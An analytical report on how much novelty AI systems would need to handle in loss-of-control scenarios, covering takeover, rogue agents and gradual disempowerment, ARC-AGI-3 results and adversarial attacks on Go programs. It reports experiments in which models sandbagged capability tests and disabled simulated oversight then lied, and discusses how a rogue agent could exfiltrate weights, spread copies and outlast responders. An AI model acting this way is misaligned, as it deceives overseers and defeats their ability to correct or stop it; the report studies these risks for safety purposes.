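# How much novelty AI systems would have to handle in different loss-of-control scenarios

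## Three ways of losing control of AI, and what it means to handle the unfamiliar

People lose control of AI when they can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter to them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this possibility in the early decades of computing, and lawmakers have recently taken it up. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in a study for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce.

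People use "losing control of AI" to describe very different events. An AI system might seize power within days. A group of AI agents might escape from a company's computers and keep running despite every attempt to remove them. Or a government might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back. Some people who study AI are reassured because these systems do far better on kinds of task they have practised than in situations unlike anything in their training. They reason that a system that copes badly with surprises will not outwit people who are trying to stop it. Whether they are right depends on how much of each scenario an AI system would have to work out afresh, and how much it could carry out with skills it already has.

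Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". While recovery is possible, there is still work for responders, the people and organisations that try to find, contain or shut down an AI system. The broader definition above also includes cases that people later correct. Many important steps, such as an agent's escape from a first attempt to shut it down, happen before anyone knows whether people will regain control.

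### The three families of scenario

In a rapid takeover, one or more AI systems quickly gain so much power that people cannot reverse it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) surveys the arguments that this could happen. In the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument, a model learns enough about its situation to recognise that it is being trained. It behaves as its trainers wish, wins their trust, is deployed, and later seizes power so that it can control its own rewards permanently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities with planning and strategic awareness, meaning an understanding of what they could gain from power. A takeover would have to succeed against whole governments, probably on the first attempt, because a failed one would alert everyone.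 Of the three scenarios, this one therefore seems the most likely to require an AI to think quickly in unfamiliar circumstances.

Rogue agents would have to handle much less novelty. An agent is an AI model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. A set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission is a rogue deployment, and it can put itself beyond control by continuing to run while responders look for it. The central ability is autonomous replication, which Uuk and colleagues split into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and adaptation to whatever it meets there. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers presented files to a model as its own weights and gave it the opportunity to copy them to new servers, which it did. They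 also report that the models tested up to then could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. An agent with no legal existence meets this mundane obstacle early.

People can lose control of AI gradually, without any escape or attack, as institutions give AI systems more autonomy. Companies, ministries and banks hand decisions to these systems because they are fast, cheap and mostly right, and because a firm that insists on human judgement may lose business to one that does not. Uuk and colleagues name competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as the usual causes. Over time, the decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can check them or step in, though no clear moment marks the loss of control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment.

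### Active and passive loss, and degrees of it

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems work against oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or disabling the software that monitors them. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions and other functions of society that their own control weakens. Takeovers and rogue agents are active and institutional drift is passive, but a scenario can involve both. For example, people may choose to put an AI system in charge of a great deal and then find that it resists when they try to take back control.

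*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which reviews how the literature divides the subject, lists intentional versus unintentional loss of control as a separate distinction. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might design or instruct an AI system to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free of it. A human accomplice can greatly reduce the novelty the system has to handle by doing the thinking that it cannot.

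Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by its outcome rather than by how it comes about. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they defined three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Their economic damage falls short of the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
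- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is their example.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, and they used economic impact as a proxy for both axes. A bigger limitation for this report is that they left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, so a world in which everyone is alive but nobody can overrule the machines has no clear place on their chart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does cover such a world, since it counts a permanent dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, as well as extinction, as possible forms of irrecoverable loss. The degrees are still useful, because an AI system that could never cause a strict loss of control might easily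 cause a deviation, so an argument that rules out the first does not necessarily rule out the second.

### No agreed list of required abilities

Stix and colleagues found that writers give incompatible accounts of how capable an AI system would have to be for people to lose control of it. Some expect loss of control once AI systems become more intelligent than people, others expect it only with superintelligence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Bengio and colleagues report that experts also don't agree on which combination of abilities would be needed, or at what level. They list seven abilities that might be needed: agentic capabilities (acting and planning without supervision), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances), evasion of oversight, persuasion, and autonomous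 replication and adaptation.

Two of the seven definitions imply an ability to handle the unfamiliar, though none of the seven abilities is named for it. Agentic capability includes reaching goals "in spite of obstacles", and a replicating system has to adapt as well as copy itself. How hard these two are depends entirely on which obstacles the system meets, so a list of abilities isn't enough to judge their difficulty.

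Uuk and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They picked eight properties that the threat models treat as necessary, including strategic deception, self-preservation, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way a system earns its reward) and autonomous replication, and collected 19 studies that test for them. Three members of the team then rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious gaps. They use the phrase to grade the evidence, not to estimate a probability. No study got the top rating for applying to real conditions. The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, so the team labelled that property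 speculative.

Two features of this assessment limit its use here. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues describe them as a generation behind. Their judgement that situational awareness is weakly implausible is already hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. More important, the assessment leaves out passive and delegated pathways and concentrates on AI systems that seek power. That is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but it means that the most systematic review of the evidence does not cover the scenarios in which AI systems may need the least ingenuity.

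### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, a person's stock of learned knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems. In people the two tend to go together. People have limited time to learn and poor memories, so someone who has learned a great deal has usually been quick at working things out. The two are less closely linked in large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots and agents, which train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes and retain a great deal of it. An LLM can therefore pass a demanding exam largely by using stored patterns, and an observer who interprets the result as they would a student's will overestimate how well the LLM would do on a problem unlike anything in its training.

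LLMs do more than recite. Fluid and crystallized intelligence are better thought of as two ends of a scale, which runs from applying a rule of thumb that works in one narrow setting, such as giving the well-known answer to a well-known riddle, to arriving in a strange place with a strange problem, learning how things work there, and inventing the tools to deal with it. Most real tasks fall in between. If someone reverses the terms of a famous riddle, a system that relies on the stored answer gets it wrong. Earlier LLMs often made this mistake, and later ones began to detect the change. Chess performance also rose sharply with models that reason at length before they answer, although the amount of chess in their training data had probably not changed much. This is some evidence that LLMs have moved toward the fluid end of the scale.

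Training can make a once-novel kind of problem familiar. A model that has worked through a vast number of programming exercises may reason flexibly about a program it has never seen, but lose most of that flexibility when the subject changes. LLMs have also looked better at adjusting to a surprise within an hour than at learning a new line of work over several months.

For these reasons, it helps to use terms that describe a system's relation to a task rather than a general quality of its mind. *Practised competence* is skill at a kind of task the system has met many times in training or use. *Novelty-handling* is working out what to do when neither training nor stored knowledge supplies a ready response. *Improvisation* is novelty-handling while acting, under time pressure and without rehearsal. How much of it current systems can do has to be measured, and the answer changes from month to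 month. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still write that agents often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, but newer models' results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, are a better guide to current abilities.

### The claim under test

Some AI forecasters claim that weak fluid intelligence in AI systems protects people against loss of control. They base this on scheming, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Developers can test such a system regularly, examine its internal workings for signs of deception, use specialised AI systems to monitor it, and harden the computers it runs on. A scheming system has to get past all of these safeguards, including ones it has never encountered, without being able to rehearse.

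Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test of dangerous abilities, shows why this might be hard. To do it well, a system has to guess what the testers are looking for, choose a score they will believe, and keep its failures consistent across tests. Because overseers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, the system would have to do much of this within a single forward pass, one run of the network's calculations, which produces only a fragment of text. A system with immense knowledge but poor general reasoning would probably make a mistake somewhere.

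Those who make the argument add that the protection lasts only as long as the weakness, and that researchers may find a kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples. Safety methods developed on LLMs might then fail, and AI abilities could jump abruptly because the computing power to exploit the discovery would already exist. AI systems whose skill at programming and running experiments comes only from practice could speed up the research and make the discovery happen sooner.

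This reasoning is sound for a system that has something to hide from overseers who are looking, but it doesn't cover every scenario. An agent on a rented server that nobody monitors does not face those layers, and an institution that has willingly delegated its decisions to AI need not contain a scheming system. Even inside the laboratory, crude deception takes little ingenuity. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored below their usual level on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In other experiments, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The experimenters had supplied the motive and the opportunity, so these results are weak evidence about subtle scheming, but they do show that a model can deceive without being exceptionally good at improvising.

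A single realistic scenario that relies on practised competence would refute the claim that AI systems with weak fluid intelligence *cannot* cause a loss of control. A weaker claim is that weak fluid intelligence makes loss of control harder to cause, which raises the question of how much harder, and in which scenarios.

### Grading the demand for novelty

Novelty demand is how much novelty AI systems would have to handle in a given scenario. There is no established scale for it, so this report uses its own grades to compare different scenarios. These grades are judgements rather than measurements.

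| Feature | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | A kind of task the system has met many times | Familiar parts in a new combination | No stored method fits |
| Opposition | Nobody is trying to stop the system | Fixed defences, such as passwords and filters | People who look for weaknesses and change their methods |
| Time to respond | Weeks or more, or the system can wait | Hours or days | Minutes or less |
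| Chance to retry | Failures are cheap and attempts plentiful | A few attempts, each of which leaves traces | One failure ends the attempt |
| Who does the adapting | People, institutions or trial and error across many copies | The system shares the work with others | The system itself, during the action |

Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because a low grade on one feature can cancel a high grade on another. For example, suppose an AI agent has to get past an identity check to rent computing power. If there is only one provider, the agent has only one attempt, and failure alerts the police, it needs a method it can trust in advance. If there are hundreds of providers and a refusal has no consequences, it can send the same mediocre application to all of them until a careless one accepts it. The check is the same in both cases, but the agent has to handle far less novelty in the second.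 If a human accomplice lends it a passport, it has to handle almost none.

The grades also apply to individual steps first, and to whole scenarios only through those steps. A takeover may consist of fifty routine operations and a single moment that nobody could have prepared for. The system must then be able to handle that moment for the plan to work, unless it can find a way around it.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

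Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, has a theorem that makes part of this exact. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator that tries to keep the outcome steady. The disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Here is a small case with four disturbances and two responses:

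| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | w | x |
| Disturbance 2 | x | w |
| Disturbance 3 | y | z |
| Disturbance 4 | z | y |

If the regulator plays A, B, A, B against the four rows in turn, it gets w, w, y, y. It cannot get fewer than two different outcomes, because no outcome appears twice in the same column. To repeat an outcome in a new row, the regulator has to switch to a column it has not yet used for that outcome, so with two columns it can get the same outcome in at most two rows. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at most c rows can share an outcome, so at least r/c different outcomes remain.

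If there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 64/8 = 8 outcomes remain, whatever the regulator does. Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. In bits (base-2 logarithms), 64 disturbances are 6 bits and 8 responses are 3 bits, which leaves 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. The regulator would need 64 responses to hold the outcome to a single value. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". He gave the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, whose camera needs at least twenty settings if the negatives are all to come out alike.

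The result assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, so if the regulator never changes its response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. In practice, many disturbances often make no difference even when nobody reacts, and Ashby extended the theorem to cover them. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With k = 4, the 64 disturbances and 8 responses leave at least 2 outcomes (6 − 2 − 3 = 1 bit), and with k = 8 the regulator may be able to hold a single one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering and warns against the popular version of the law that leaves it out. A bacterium finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement.

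The law sets a minimum requirement for control, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. A regulator with plenty of responses still fails if it cannot tell which disturbance has occurred or if it picks the wrong response. Nor can anyone count the possible disturbances in a real conflict. But the law does identify what a regulator can draw on, and it applies to either side of a struggle over AI.

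If a rogue agent is the regulator, the outcome it has to keep steady is its own continued operation. The disturbances are responders' moves, such as revoking its passwords, blocking its network addresses, seizing a server, or persuading a payment company to close an account. The agent can reply from practised competence, and a system that has absorbed most of what people have written about computer networks starts with a very large stock of replies. Copies of the agent on a thousand machines are buffering in the strict sense, because seizing one server leaves the outcome unchanged and the agent need not reply at all. The agent has to improvise only when responders find a move that neither its stock of replies nor its spare copies can absorb. Competent responders will look for such moves, so opposition has its own row in the grading.

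The roles in Ashby's law can also be reversed, so that people are the regulator and AI systems produce the disturbances, as in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, through disruption by systems far below superintelligence. It also separates intrinsic variety, which is what a controller can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. A heating system has less effective than intrinsic variety if its owner sets it never to run at full power. The same is true of a regulator's office that has the legal power to switch off a bank's AI systems but will never use it because the bank would stop working.

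If such an office has 8 procedures and the AI systems it supervises can go wrong in 64 ways that matter, then without buffering at least 8 different outcomes will get through, some of them presumably bad. If the bank installs more systems and the number of ways doubles to 128, the minimum doubles to 16, even though no single system has become better at handling the unfamiliar. The office can add procedures, or it can narrow what the AI systems may do. But according to Chin and colleagues, rules that keep a subordinate system in line with its owner's goals usually also reduce its capacity to deal with trouble. That capacity may be the reason the bank bought the system.

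## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: how well AI systems now cope with unfamiliar tasks

Anyone relying on AI systems' weak fluid intelligence to keep them under control needs to know whether it is still weak. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of fluid intelligence made up of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The leading models that spring scored below 1%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

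### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark and describes its format. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do, what the shapes are, or what counts as winning. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

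The designers tried to make stored knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". They presuppose only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, that a shape has an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. The games also had to differ from one another. As a rough test, the designers considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

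In cd82, a public game featured in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player controls a container of paint and has to recreate a target pattern shown at the top left. The game requires all four abilities that the benchmark covers. *Exploration* means pressing keys to find out that one turns the container and another applies the paint. *Modelling* means inferring from these observations that the container's orientation determines which side receives the paint. *Goal-setting* means recognising, without a hint, that the pattern in the corner is a target. *Planning and execution* means finding a sequence of turns and paint applications that reproduces the pattern, and changing it if the result looks wrong. Of 11 people who tried cd82, eight completed it, and two never got past level 2.

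An AI system scores well only if it uses few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, its score for the level is (h/a)², capped at 1.15. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. Because of the squaring, a system that finds solutions by trying everything scores close to zero even if it finishes. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the weights in a five-level game run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15 = 7/15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

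The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, explains that this means only that at least two people, out of a panel of around ten, completed each game. In the 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, players finished the whole game 145 times, or 42%. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of a typical person at a first attempt.

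### From below 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% in the spring. The models often noticed what an action did but couldn't build on it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand, and mistook another for the arcade game Breakout. Stored knowledge hurt the models here, because they spent their moves testing the rules of familiar games. Completing a level could also mislead them. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a false theory of what a click did, applied it to the second level, and never recovered.

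Scores then rose within a few months. All figures below are for the semi-private set, 55 games the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
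| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores of the three later models. Fable 5.2's entry in the last column is the higher of its two published scores.

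The improvement is confined to some models. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, also has Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% in November. But xAI's Grok 4.7 reached only 10.1% in September, and in October a DeepSeek model scored 5.8% and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. A forecast about how well "AI systems" cope with unfamiliar situations therefore has to specify which systems it covers.

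### Why memory matters so much

Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the provider's harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. When that record grows too long, the software summarizes it, a step called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what went wrong without these features. After every move, the standard harness discarded the reasoning that had led to it. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public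 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Astra gained even more. ARC Prize tested it at six reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and 62.7% at the maximum. In OpenAI's harness, the scores were 96.7% and 98.6%, and the 99.9% came from a setting in between. The better runs were also cheaper. The best one cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

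TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is right. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because OpenAI's harness contains no information about the games. Astra still had to discover the rules and goals itself, and the harness only let it remember what it had discovered. Chollet made a similar distinction in July when, according to The Decoder, he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer.

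A harness built for particular games is different under the grading used here, because people have done part of the adapting in advance. In early tests for the foundation, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game, tr87, from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the same model scored 0% with or without it. Researchers had built the harness around a few of the public games, and their ideas worked for some of the others and failed for the rest.

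The dependence on memory also matters outside the benchmark, because an AI agent running on a stolen or rented computer cannot count on OpenAI's memory features. Without a substitute, it might handle surprises much less well than the best scores suggest. But a substitute appears to be cheap. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on a freely available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that played without internet access on a single graphics card. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder tuned the system for this competition, with additional training for one of the submitted versions, so the score is weak evidence of how well the agent would do elsewhere. But the system shows that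 an agent can keep a useful memory in ordinary files without help from a large AI company.

### Turning a strange game into a familiar kind of problem

Astra's notes suggest how it did so well. It recorded each game in its own shorthand, which resembled algebra or computer code. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan for the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Other notes tracked where objects were, what each control did, and which way the player was facing. Opus 5 had done something similar in July. According to The Decoder, it translated games into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections.

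ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for the combat rules, one to predict the patrols' movements, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

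The method works for weaker models too, if someone tells them to use it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness, reached 95.4%. Two Anthropic models together reached 99%. The public games are easier than the private ones, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun the games that had gone badly, then kept the better score. Even so, the 80-point gap suggests that Sol already had much of the necessary ability in July, and that it lacked a memory and a good procedure more than intelligence.

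This makes fluid and crystallized intelligence harder to tell apart. LLMs have had a great deal of practice writing and correcting programs, so a model that can describe a strange game as a program has turned an unfamiliar problem into a very familiar kind. People do something similar when they use a spreadsheet or draw a diagram. But relying on programs implies that AI systems will cope best with unfamiliar situations that have definite rules, because those are the ones a program can capture.

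Astra's success could be explained by trial and error or by practice on similar games, but trial and error is easy to rule out. In OpenAI's harness and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, but it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

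It is harder to rule out that Astra had practised on similar games. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' code for colours in its reasoning without having been told it. ARC Prize reports no such clue for Astra and calls its result meaningful progress towards generalization, though not proof of artificial general intelligence. Even if OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented games, the private games would still have had rules it had never seen, and Astra would have been practising how to work out rules. That skill would also be useful in the real world, provided it carries over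 to tasks that don't involve coloured grids.

### Open problems in mathematics

Results in mathematics suggest that AI systems can also cope with unfamiliar tasks outside games. A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, because no one has written it down, yet AI systems have solved some famous ones. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize connect these results with ARC-AGI-3. They point to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it, and to Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In their view, the proofs and the games draw on the same abilities to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore. They add that AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. By this description,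 people still choose and state the problems.

Success at the games and success at proofs have not always gone together. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, even though it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time. Someone judging it only by the games would have concluded that it could barely deal with anything new. Observers could also overestimate a system, because one that excels at both games and proofs may still do badly at something else.

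### Vague goals and slow feedback

AI systems are most likely to struggle with work in which success is hard to recognise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its result can be checked exactly, as with a proof or a program that has to pass a test.

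*ARC-AGI-3* offers a reason for such a gap. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The models learn to reason from that feedback, and building systems to provide it is expensive. The foundation wrote this in April, and the first condition now looks too strict, since Astra mastered games for which hardly any relevant knowledge exists. The second condition has held up better, since success can be verified both in mathematics and in the games, where a level ends when the player has won.

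There is much less evidence on open-ended work, and it comes from informal trials. In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, gave Claude Fable 5.2 several loosely specified jobs: do the most impressive thing it could, hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct history's hardest humanities class, and do original academic research (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Mowshowitz found the research interesting and useful, and Mollick called the model "jagged AGI", meaning close to general intelligence but uneven. These are one user's impressions, with no human comparison and no agreed standard of success, but they suggest that current models are not helpless when given a vague request.

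ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, may be a better test. The foundation intends it to measure what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. It might still not cover a job in which the worker finds out after three months whether a decision was right. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't cover such a job, because successful human players needed a median of only about eight minutes per game. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can learn within a session, but not evidence that it can learn a profession.

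### How far the premise still holds

The best current models do very well on both ARC-AGI-3 and open mathematical problems, so it is no longer true in general that AI cannot handle novelty. Both are demanding on two of the five features of novelty demand, because the tasks are unfamiliar and the system has to do the adapting itself.

The games and the proofs are much less demanding on the other three features. There is no time pressure, because the game doesn't advance until the player moves and a conjecture can stay open for decades. Mistakes do little harm, since a wasted move only lowers the score and a failed proof can be thrown away. There is also no opponent who adapts. The patrols in tu93 oppose the player, but all the games are deterministic, so a player who has learned the rules can predict them, whereas a human guard who had been fooled once would change the route. Neither result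 shows how a model would fare against an opponent who studies it and looks for its weaknesses, and a system can be superhuman at a game and still be vulnerable to such an opponent.

Clear feedback deserves as much attention as these features, because a system that can't tell which attempts succeeded may keep repeating the same mistake. Many technical steps in a loss of control give clear feedback, such as whether a password works or a copied program runs on a new server. These steps resemble the games in this respect, so it would be unwise to expect unfamiliarity alone to stop a leading model from completing them. When a system tries to deceive an overseer, however, the overseer may become suspicious without showing it, and the system may learn of its mistake only when people shut it down. For steps of that kind, the premise has not been refuted, but the evidence for it is weak, and much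 of the earlier evidence came from models that had to play without remembering their own thoughts.

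## Superhuman Go programs beaten by an amateur: opponents who search for weaknesses

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, then learned the adversary's method from records of its games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

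### How the adversary won

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Each tries to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning from any position. It looks ahead through possible continuations and judges the resulting positions with the same network. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had finished training, so its policy, the rule that turns a position into a move, was fixed. Losing did not change the policy, so the program could lose in the same way repeatedly.

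The adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could give the copy's network any position and see its response, but it had no access to the numbers inside. Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary's first trick was to get KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against a KataGo that did not look ahead. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

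When they repeated the training against the repaired program, the adversary found a much stronger trick. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often revised the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. Looking further ahead helped, but not nearly enough:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
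|---|---|---|
| None (no looking ahead) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. KataGo lost even with this much calculation, probably because the network judges the positions at the end of each line of play. If the network misjudges rings, the calculation will be wrong too until it happens to reach the capture itself.

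Pelrine's wins show that the adversary had not merely memorised a lucky sequence of moves. Pelrine won more than 90% of the games played online against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, which are strong Go programs built by other teams.

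### Repairs that stopped only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games began from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the retrained program could beat the original adversary in all 50 games of a test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained program, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different version of the trick.

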